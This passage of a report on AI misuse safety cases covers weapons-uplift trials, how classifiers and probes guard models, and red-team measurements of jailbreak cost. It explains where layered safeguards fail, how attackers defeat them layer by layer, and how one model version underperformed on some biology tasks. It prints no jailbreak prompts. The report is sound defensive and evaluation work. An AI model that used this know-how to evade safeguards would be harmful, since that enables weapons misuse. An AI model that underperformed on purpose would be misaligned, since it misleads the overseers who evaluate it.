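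Anthropic interprets the result to mean that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every pair had the model, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would otherwise have been. The graders also had to estimate the time saved, since nobody did the same work without AI. With only three pairs on each side, a couple of unusually good generalists could have produced the result.

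Anthropic also ran two exercises on weapons. In the chemical weapons exercise, seven chemists with PhDs used the model while three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group, but the plans faced practical obstacles that the model couldn't resolve. In the biological weapons exercise, five teams of three worked on a catastrophic scenario. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan.

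Specialists who probed the model were impressed by its command of the literature and its ability to combine knowledge from different fields. They also found that it seldom proposed new approaches, that its plans were overly optimistic, and that it sometimes went ahead with a plan after pointing out flaws in it. Anthropic could not test whether any of the biological designs would have worked.

This evidence is enough to rule out a safety case for Mythos 5 that covers only novices, because such a case depends on the model adding no risk by helping anyone else. It does not measure how much the model would raise a well-resourced group's chance of success.

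The finding applies to a particular model and not to weaker ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives only limited uplift to attackers who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons.

### Old models and inexperienced users

Laboratory trial results tend to be out of date by the time they are published, because developers have released newer models. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants got access to GPT-5 only 15 days before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

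A developer might use benchmark scores to update the result of an old trial. If a new model scores about the same as the models in the trial, the result may still apply. If it scores much higher, the uplift could be larger, but the benchmark doesn't show by how much. The mid-2025 models already did very well on biology benchmarks, yet the trial could detect little benefit to people who used them in the laboratory.

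Another problem is weak elicitation, which means getting less out of a model than a skilled user could. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, while novices with models averaged 0.253. In the laboratory trial, some participants hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. But those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging people to use them more may not be enough.

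Including these failures in a trial is reasonable if the aim is to estimate what a typical novice can do today, because real novices would use the models badly too. But a safety case has to hold for as long as the model is available, while people get more practice and developers build better tools. Attackers may also be more motivated than paid participants. Anthropic dealt with the problem by pairing biologists with experts in using language models, but such teams have rare skills, so the results may overstate what a lone novice could do.

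The uplift can also look smaller than it is if the test version of the model refuses or underperforms. Anthropic ran its expert probing and weapons exercises on an earlier version of Mythos 5 without safeguards. That version still showed some tendency to do this on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic didn't think this changed its conclusions. Ideally, the developer would find and correct such cases. Giving participants a jailbroken model wouldn't solve the problem, because the result would also depend on the safeguards.

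### From trial results to a success curve

The calculation by Clymer and colleagues uses a curve showing how likely an attempt is to succeed for each amount of time the attacker puts in, rather than a single success rate. The developer needs one curve for attackers without the model and another for attackers with the unguarded model. Measuring effort in time lets the developer add the hours an attacker would lose to safeguards, and then average over how long different attackers would keep trying.

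A trial can supply the beginning of each curve if researchers record when participants succeed. Hong and colleagues plotted the share of each group that had completed each task by a given day. For growing cells, the curves end at 69% for people with models and 55% for those without. For the three core tasks together, both curves end near 6% after at most 156 hours in the laboratory. A real attempt could take many months, so the trial covers only a small part of the curve.

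Experts first have to estimate how likely a novice without the model would be to succeed over longer periods, including the stages that the trial left out. They then use the capability evidence to draw the curve for the model without safeguards. For example, they can multiply the chance of success at each point by some factor, or assume that the model makes people work faster.

To see the difference, suppose experts estimate that a novice without the model has a 0.1% chance of success after two months, 0.2% after three, 0.5% after six, 0.75% after nine, 1% after twelve and 1.2% after eighteen. The table applies both methods to these invented figures. The first two multipliers are the middle and the top of the range Hong and colleagues estimated for a single task.

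| Time invested | Without the model | Chance multiplied by 1.42 | Chance multiplied by 2.62 | Work 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| 6 months | 0.50% | 0.71% | 1.31% | 0.75% |
| 12 months | 1.00% | 1.42% | 2.62% | 1.20% |

Both multipliers are compatible with the same trial, but at six months the higher one adds 0.81 percentage points and the lower one 0.21, almost a fourfold difference. The last column uses a different method, in which a novice with the model achieves in two months what would otherwise take three. This doubles the chance of success for an attempt that lasts two months, but raises it by only a fifth for one that lasts a year. If most attackers give up early, a model that saves time could be more dangerous than its effect on long attempts suggests.

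Multiplying the chance of success only works when success is rare. Applying 2.62 to the 55% who grew cells without models would give 144%, which is impossible. For tasks like this, the developer can multiply the odds instead.

The laboratory trial also allows a rare check of expert predictions. In a companion survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. That would have been about 9 people without models and 21 with them, but the actual numbers were 5 and 4, so the predictions were too high for both groups. In a safety case, overestimating how well people do with the model makes it look more dangerous, while overestimating how well they do without it makes it look safer, because less is left for the model to add.

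One survey isn't enough to correct for a consistent bias. The researchers were wrong in the other direction about growing cells, which novices found much easier than the researchers had expected. A developer could ask the experts who draw its curves to also forecast the next trial, and publish their forecasts alongside the results. Reviewers would then have some basis for deciding how much to trust the parts of the curve that no trial has tested.

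## Choosing safeguards and deciding how much to credit each

Once the developer has estimated how much uplift the unguarded model would give attackers, it has to choose safeguards and decide how much of that uplift they remove. A safeguard can block an answer, delay an attacker, detect misuse so that the developer can respond, or deter people from trying. The developer should credit each safeguard only with effects for which there is evidence. Offline monitoring, for example, gets no credit for blocking, because it reviews answers after users have received them.

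| Safeguard | What it works on | Possible credit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation, inside the model itself | Blocking, mainly of plain requests | A widely known jailbreak gets past it |
| Input classifier | The user's prompt | Blocking before the model answers | It scores a harmful prompt as harmless |
| Output classifier | The answer as the model writes it | Blocking partway through | It misses the harm or stops the answer too late |
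| Offline monitoring | Stored conversations | Detection | There is no record, or nobody acts on the finding |
| Bans with identity checks | A user's history of flagged requests | Delay and deterrence | Nothing flags the user, or a new account is easy to get |
| Trusted access | A customer's identity, purpose and security | Indirect: it makes strict classifiers easier to live with | The developer approves the wrong customer, or someone steals an approved account |

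### Refusal training

Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, because the model itself refuses requests. In Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, the developer trains the assistant to follow written principles that rule out help with the chosen route to harm.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak defence against anyone who uses a jailbreak. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that current training techniques are not robust enough to be a sufficient safeguard. In May 2025, Anthropic said that widely known universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models without classifiers.

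Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much each layer contributed on a sample of prompts from a red-team exercise. The prompts got harmful answers from the unguarded model about 16% of the time, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The unguarded figure is low, probably because the red team had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards.

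These prompts came from people trying to beat a guarded system, so they are weak evidence of how refusal training handles someone who just types in a dangerous question. Refusal training probably deserves real credit for stopping casual requests, but very little for stopping a persistent attacker. More training on successful attacks may do little to change this. In early experiments by Sharma and colleagues, the improvement from such training did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

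### How Constitutional Classifiers are built

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise harmful content from a set of written rules, called a constitution. Sharma and colleagues built them as follows:

1. They wrote the rules in plain language. One list covers content to block, such as how to scale up production of a restricted chemical. Another covers content to allow, such as high-school chemistry, and without it the classifiers block too many harmless questions.
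2. An unguarded model wrote questions covering the categories in both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers used another model to remove any refusals, which would have made poor training examples.
3. They made the examples more varied by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model generate new attacks, and added a pool of harmless material from contractors.
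4. They trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier scores the prompt. The output classifier updates its score with each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, predicting from the text so far whether the full answer will be harmful.
5. They chose the scores at which the classifiers block. They looked for thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. When an answer crosses its threshold, the system stops it midway.

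This method is attractive mainly because the developer can respond to a new threat by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers, without retraining the much larger model they protect.

A classifier can also flag a harmful answer without the system stopping it in time. In a test on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, Sharma and colleagues found 117 cases (1.17%) in which the user would have seen harmful information before the system cut the answer off. During the red-team exercise, a software error also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Good classifier scores don't show that the blocking works, so a developer has to test the whole system as users will encounter it.

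### What the classifiers cost

The prototype that went through more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, with rules about chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but the evidence for its robustness came from automated tests. The figures for the two systems often appear together, but a safety case can't combine the prototype's robustness with the later version's lower refusal rate and running cost.

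The refusal rate also depends on the rules. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's original rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the increase they measured with the chemical weapons rules.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of successor designs, also from Anthropic. The first was an "exchange classifier", which assesses the answer together with the prompt. The older output classifier judged answers on their own, but some answers look harmless unless one knows the question. The exchange classifier was more robust in red-teaming, but it used a larger model to check the answers and needed 50% more computing power.

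To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front, which checks everything and passes anything suspicious, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run, so the pair costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for just over three-quarters of that, so any further large saving had to come from a cheaper first check.

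A linear probe is a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model has already produced while processing the conversation, so it adds almost no compute. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
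|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The costs in the table are relative to the older classifiers, so the final system does not add 3.5% to the cost of the protected model. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement over the published figure therefore seems to come from something other than the new architecture, such as better training or different thresholds.

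Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach to cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Performance improved further when a probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to the language model, although the error bars were wide. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

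The savings make it practical to check all traffic, but they don't make the checks harder to evade. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones, so they had to design new kinds of probe. Their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The study covered only users' prompts, not the model's answers.

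### Safeguards that act later

Anthropic's 2024 plans for offline monitoring described a system in which a small model scans conversations and a stronger one examines anything suspicious. This monitoring can cover only what the company keeps, so even a perfect monitor would miss an attacker whose conversations leave no record. Anthropic says its monitoring is subject to data retention and privacy limits.

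To claim credit for detection, the developer needs to know how much misuse the monitoring misses. A bug bounty provides some evidence, because the developer knows that participants are trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring on bounty accounts for this reason. If participants found 50 working jailbreaks and the monitoring flagged 40, it would have detected 80% of them. The rate could be lower for real attackers, who have more reason to hide what they are doing. Detection reduces risk only if the developer then blocks the jailbreak or stops the user, so its value depends on how quickly that happens.

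Bans slow an attacker down. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the requests are bad enough, a staff member reviews them and reports the user to the authorities.

Clymer and colleagues suggest testing bans separately from the other safeguards. If the developer kept banning its red team, the team would have less time to look for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. Instead, the developer tells team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods the team can't try.

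Suppose a red teamer spends 20 hours finding a way past the classifiers and would have been banned five times in the process. If each new account takes six hours to get, the bans add 30 hours, for a total of 50. But bans depend on the classifiers detecting misuse, so once an attacker has a jailbreak that none of them detects, bans add no further delay. The developer would double-count its protection if it treated bans as a separate safeguard that still works after the classifiers fail.

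Deterrence is the hardest effect to credit. The prospect of a police report may well discourage people, but a red team can't measure this because its members have permission to attack the system and face no punishment. Without evidence from elsewhere, the cautious choice is to give deterrence no numerical credit, while recognizing that it may reduce risk further.

### When layers fail together

Developers often describe their safeguards as layers, each of which can catch what the others miss. How much this helps depends on whether the layers miss the same things.

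Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 harmful requests and faces three safeguards that miss 10%, 10% and 20% of such requests when tested separately. If the failures are independent, 1,000 requests get past the first safeguard, 100 get past the second, and 20 get past the third. The combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

Now suppose that every request that gets past the first safeguard also gets past the second, which could happen if the developer trained both on the same examples. The same 1,000 requests get past both, and the third safeguard misses 200 of them. The combined miss rate is now 2%, ten times higher than before, although each safeguard still has the same score in its own test. If the third safeguard also missed everything the first one missed, the rate would be 10%, and the second and third safeguards would add nothing.

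The developer therefore needs to know how often the second safeguard fails on requests that have already got past the first. Sharma and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 2% of the time with refusal training and an input classifier, and 0.5% of the time once the output classifier was added. The output classifier therefore let through roughly a quarter of the attacks that had got past the other two safeguards. A safety case should use this figure, even if the output classifier misses a much smaller share of an ordinary test set.

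Layers that work in different ways are more likely to miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated on jailbreak attempts than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same data on which they reported the results, which could make the results look better than they should. This probably matters little here, since averaging the two scores worked almost as well.

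Even a miss rate measured on the combined system applies only to the attacks in the test. Real attackers can work on whichever layer is blocking them, and they have defeated layered filters one layer at a time. Multiplying the layers' miss rates therefore doesn't give the chance that a determined attacker will succeed. For such an attacker, it is more useful to measure how much time each additional layer adds to the attack.

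### False alarms

A developer could catch more misuse by setting its classifiers to block at lower scores, but this would also block more harmless conversations. Because serious misuse is rare, even a classifier with a very low error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and ten of them are harmful. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% blocks about 10,000 harmless conversations a day. If it catches nine of the ten harmful ones, only about one in 1,100 blocked conversations is harmful. Checking every blocked conversation by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 830 hours a day. The developer can't ban everyone the classifier flags, either, because almost all of the flagged conversations are harmless.

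Using a slower model as a second check helps a great deal. If it correctly clears 99% of the harmless conversations that the first classifier flagged, about 100 of them remain, which a small team can read. But it may also clear some of the nine harmful ones.

The developer doesn't know how many conversations are harmful. If there were 1,000 harmful conversations a day instead of ten, about 8% of the conversations blocked by the same classifier would be harmful, so a flag would be much stronger evidence against a user.

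An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. If 1% of the 10 million conversations are about biology and all the false positives are among them, the classifier blocks about 10% of harmless biology conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Fixing jailbreaks can add to these false positives. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, false positives on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

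Biology is particularly difficult because useful and dangerous work can look alike. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate. The safety case also needs to show that misses did not rise as false alarms fell.

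### Trusted access

Better classifiers can't remove the conflict entirely. After the August 2026 update, Fable 5 still diverted dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic proposes to solve this with trusted access.

Under its 2025 system, Anthropic considered only organisations it had an established relationship with. It checked that they were legitimate, had basic security measures and had followed its usage policy. Approved users received exemptions from particular classifier actions, and the company could switch the classifiers back on if it found signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is also limited to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers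 doing beneficial work.

Trusted access on its own adds risk because it opens a route with weaker protection. Its benefits are indirect: it lets the developer keep stricter classifiers for everyone else, and it gives legitimate users less reason to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic counts the second effect in favour of its safeguards, since fewer people searching should mean fewer jailbreaks for attackers to find and copy.

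The developer can't credit the classifiers with blocking requests from users who are exempt from them. It needs a separate argument that vetting, monitoring and account security protect against misuse of those users' accounts about as well. The policy behind Anthropic's ASL-3 protections required "equivalent levels of assurance" from the alternative controls.

A small chance of failure at each customer can add up to a large chance overall. Suppose 200 organisations have access and each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking login details that an attacker could use. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 63%. Anthropic watches for leaked credentials and sets security requirements for trusted users, which should make leaks less likely and reduce how long a stolen login works.

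### Where the credit stops

Evidence about safeguards applies to a particular way of using the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, like their predecessors, are the same model with different safeguards. A test of Fable's classifiers is therefore no evidence about the risk from Mythos users.

The credit a safeguard gets also depends on which topics it covers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its new classifiers covered only biological weapons, so they got no credit against chemical weapons, even though the policy threshold covered both.

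Many customers use models through cloud companies, where the developer may have less control over monitoring. Anthropic says that it applies the same classifiers and access controls in all these environments, but that offline monitoring and the response to jailbreaks differ in some technical details. It documents how its partners' environments meet its standard but keeps the documentation confidential, so outsiders can't check it. A safety case should assume that attackers will use the least protected environment they can reach, rather than average the protection across environments. If 95% of traffic has full monitoring and 5% has none, an attacker who knows this will use the 5%.

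Some developers also offer fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, even when the customer doesn't intend it. Separate classifiers can still check the conversation, but a probe relies on the model's internal numbers, which fine-tuning changes. The developer would have to test the safeguards again on fine-tuned models before claiming the same credit for them. Anthropic's 2025 report requires a new review before the company offers forms of access, such as fine-tuning, that may make safeguards harder to enforce.

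If a model's weights are stolen, its safeguards deserve almost no credit. Only refusal training stays with the model, and the thief can remove it with further training. Anthropic considers two versions of this threat, one in which the thief uses the model privately and one in which the thief makes an unprotected copy widely available. It judges both unlikely because of its security measures.

Safeguards can also stop working. Anthropic says that if its output classifiers went down while the model kept answering, it would treat the outage as somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. To address this risk, the outline by Clymer and colleagues includes a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the model is available. To support this claim, the developer needs records of outages, software changes and new exemptions,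 as well as test results from before the release.

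## Measuring the effort needed to get past the safeguards

An attacker who meets a refusal can change the request and try again, so the developer needs to know how much work it takes to get an answer, as well as how often an attempt succeeds. Attempts can rarely succeed even when a system takes little work to break. When Cunningham and colleagues put their final system through red-teaming, participants sent it about 198,000 queries and found one serious weakness. That is a success rate of about 0.0005% per query, but finding the weakness took only 30 hours.

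An attack success rate doesn't measure how much effort each attempt takes. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs 200 attempts per answer on average. A script that makes one attempt a minute would take a little over three hours, while a person who needs an hour to think of each attempt would take 200 hours. The rate also depends on who is trying. A participant who sends thousands of hopeless prompts lowers the rate, even though the safeguards are no better.

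Evasion effort is the time, skill or money an attacker needs to get harmful requests answered despite the safeguards. The success curves described earlier measure effort in time, but an expert may achieve far more in an hour than a novice, and some attackers can save time by buying a jailbreak or paying for automated attempts. A figure in hours is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports who did the work and what tools they had.

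### The requests and the red team

In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, the developer records how long the red team takes to get answers to the experts' set of harmful requests. The set covers each stage of the route to harm, in the same proportions as a real attacker's requests. Uplift trials can help in choosing the requests, because they show what novices ask. The developer keeps the set away from the staff who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune them to those requests.

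Some requests are too dangerous to show to the red team. The developer can substitute safer ones, but then has to argue that they are a fair replacement. It could show, for example, that it trained the safeguards to block the substitutes as thoroughly as the original requests.

The red team consists of contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and members of the public in a bug bounty. The contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with their results, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Bounty participants earn money only for requests that the model answers. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company, since a successful attack might delay a release and cost them money.

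Testers can word a request however they like, spread it over any number of conversations, and start with whichever requests look easiest. They can use anything available to a novice attacker, including other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. They need to know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will.

The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Testers see their score and can try again until it is high enough to move on. A real novice has no such grader and may not notice that an answer is wrong. Clymer and colleagues consider penalising wrong submissions heavily, since an attacker who follows bad instructions loses time. A penalty would be more realistic, but it only works if testers don't know the answers, and they soon will if the developer keeps reusing requests. In the example safety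 case, testers can submit without penalty, but no more than once every five minutes.

### One curve for each tester

Each tester's results give a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests answered. Bans add hours to that time, based on the separate test of identity checks described earlier.

The table shows two invented testers. Tester A spends two hours on each request, finding a new way to get it answered every time. Tester B spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak, then ten minutes on each request. The last column adds six hours for each ban, assuming eight bans for A and five for B.

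| | 1 answer | 10 answers | 40 answers | 40 answers, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | 2 hours | 20 hours | 80 hours | 128 hours |
| Tester B | 40 hours | 42 hours | 47 hours | 77 hours |

Tester A's method is much better for a specialist who lacks a single fact, and Tester B's is better for a novice who needs dozens of answers. The average hours per answer would hide this difference.

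If a third tester gives up after 60 hours without getting an answer, the developer knows only that this tester would have needed more than 60 hours, and the analysis has to treat the result that way. Leaving the tester out makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, because only the successes count. Assuming that the tester would never have succeeded may make them look stronger than they are.

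The developer then combines the curves to estimate how the time needed for any number of answers varies from person to person, and extends the estimate beyond the range of the test. Clymer and colleagues consider this extension so difficult that they recommend continuous testing instead of relying on it for long. Sharing jailbreaks also complicates the estimate. If Tester B posts the jailbreak online, the next person doesn't need to spend the 40 hours, so the fastest tester's time may be a better guide to future risk than the average. In the example safety case, the red team therefore keeps searching the internet for other people's jailbreaks after release.

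### Which choices are cautious

This design makes evasion look easier than it would be for a real novice. The testers are more skilled, see their scores, and can leave the hardest requests until last, whereas a novice has to ask for whatever the project needs next. For a more realistic result, the developer can score testers by the smallest number of requests they get answered in any one stage, so that they can't collect all their points from the easy stages.

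One choice that Clymer and colleagues describe as conservative depends heavily on an expert judgement. In real use, their hypothetical developer updates its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the test, it also updates them whenever a tester has had three requests answered, which matches the assumed limit on how many answers a novice can use in a day. If that limit is too low, a real attacker might get more out of a jailbreak than the tester did, and the test would overstate the protection.

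The request set is a bigger weakness when there are many routes to harm. Suppose five routes lead to the same kind of attack and the set covers four of them. If testers need about 50 hours to get past the safeguards on each of those four, the test result will be about 50 hours, even if an attacker could get past the safeguards on the fifth in two. Adding more requests about the first four routes wouldn't help. Clymer and colleagues' fallback, described earlier, is to test a task that should be unusually easy to get help with. But the developer then has to know which task is easiest, which is hard to judge before anyone has tried the alternatives.

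### Two studies of Anthropic's early classifiers

The human studies that Anthropic published in 2025 follow parts of this design. For the first, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including professors, experienced red teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's average answer. For most of the programme, participants could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed.

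None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and nobody succeeded on more than six even with all their reports combined.

The headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is a cautious version of the researchers' estimate, which was 4,720 hours with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They counted periods of activity in the usage logs and adjusted the total using participants' own reports of their hours. They acknowledge that relying on these reports may make the estimate too high.

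The effort per person is less impressive than the total. The central estimate averages about 26 hours per active participant, although some must have put in much more. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour, so many skilled people could have earned more elsewhere.

The choice of questions also made a large difference. Only four reports got past the safeguards on the most resistant question, but more than 30 did on the easiest. Many of the best reports did well by exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers that picked up points through volume. These results came from the prototype with the very high refusal rate, so they show that strong protection was possible, but only with more refusals than customers would accept.

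In the second study, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons and feedback from the grader. It reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

The success rate of four out of 339 may understate how often determined attackers would succeed, because many participants may have stopped after a few hours. The 50-hour average understates the effort needed, because it leaves out people who would have taken longer but gave up before finishing.

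People who had already answered seven questions still needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and answering the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback. If each new question also took three hours, another 40 answers would take 120 hours, more than double the average time for the first eight. A novice without a grader would presumably have needed even longer. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks universal, but they fall well short of the automatic procedure that Clymer and colleagues mean by the word.

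Neither study tested the classifiers that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4. The released ones were smaller and blocked fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. The hours from the public challenge give a sense of the effort a classifier can add, but a safety case for Opus 4 couldn't simply adopt them. Anthropic tested the release candidates with automated attacks and a separate bounty.

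That bounty paid up to $26,000, which Anthropic calculates as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak. This assumes the person succeeds. If only one in ten people who worked 50 hours succeeded, the expected pay would be $52 an hour. Someone who succeeded might still get a better offer on a black market.

### How much help a jailbroken model still gives

In the public challenge, answers that got past the safeguards usually contained fewer of the expected details than the unguarded model's answers. On seven of the eight questions, they scored between 59% and 75% of the unguarded model's average. On the remaining question, they scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4.

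Much of this gap may come from the rules of the challenge. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, and on six of the eight questions their average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. Anthropic acknowledges that people would probably have done better if they had kept improving their answers. The scores also measure how closely an answer matches what the unguarded model tends to write, so they can't show whether the instructions would work.

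Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss of ability more directly. They took two attacks that had worked against older classifiers and applied them to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that people could find attacks that do less damage to the model's abilities.

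Anthropic also ran a small trial, reported alongside its 2025 safeguards, to test whether a jailbroken model helps people plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write a plan. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. Anthropic found no significant difference between the jailbreak and internet-only groups.

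With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model. The evidence that the jailbreak made the model less useful is stronger, because people with the unguarded version did significantly better. Technical problems may have contributed to the difference, because the jailbreak group had trouble reaching the model and the tool at first, though Anthropic gave them a third day to make up for it.

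A developer could use a result like this to lower its estimate of the risk from that jailbreak. Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade the model as much. Since attackers can choose among the jailbreaks they know, the safety case should assume they will use the one that preserves the most ability, unless the developer has good reason to think they won't find it.

### Later measurements in hours and dollars

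The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own experts to attack models from several companies. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort in one model as in another released six months earlier.

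In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies describes what appears to be the same comparison, giving times of about ten minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one. He attributes the increase mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to models becoming more capable.

The ten minutes and the seven hours measure somewhat different things, because the team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew. Once someone publishes an attack on the later model, the next person might also need only ten minutes to break it. The factor of 40 therefore mostly measures the protection against the first person to find an attack.

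The 40-fold change also applies only to a heavily defended field. Davies says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as an improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it is.

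Seven hours is much less than the 33 hours the fastest finisher needed in Anthropic's challenge, but the two figures don't show which system was stronger. AISI's testers are specialists with experience from many earlier attacks, and they counted a model as broken when it complied with a high proportion of harmful requests. AISI cautions that compliance may not reflect risk, because the answers could be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

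Automation makes hours of effort even harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool spends mostly money, so a developer would need to report the tool's cost as well as the hours of human work.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published on 29 July 2026, compares four models by the estimated cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers attacked each model in the same way, using a toolkit they built to combine known attack techniques automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost estimates assume an attacker with the same toolkit.

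| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below about $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every field tested, $24 for cyber alone |

The gap between the models is more informative than the exact figures. All four faced the same attacks, so differences in the testers' skill can't explain the gap.

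The $14,000 figure is a limit on what FAR.AI's search would have found, and a different method could be cheaper. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and reports that for some models a skilled person found around ten times as many universal jailbreaks. It also held some attacks back. Even if the figure is accurate, it is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues' novice might have. A safety case based on that attacker would need further evidence that a novice couldn't build or obtain such a toolkit, or that a search costing $30,000 would still fail.

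### What finding nothing can show

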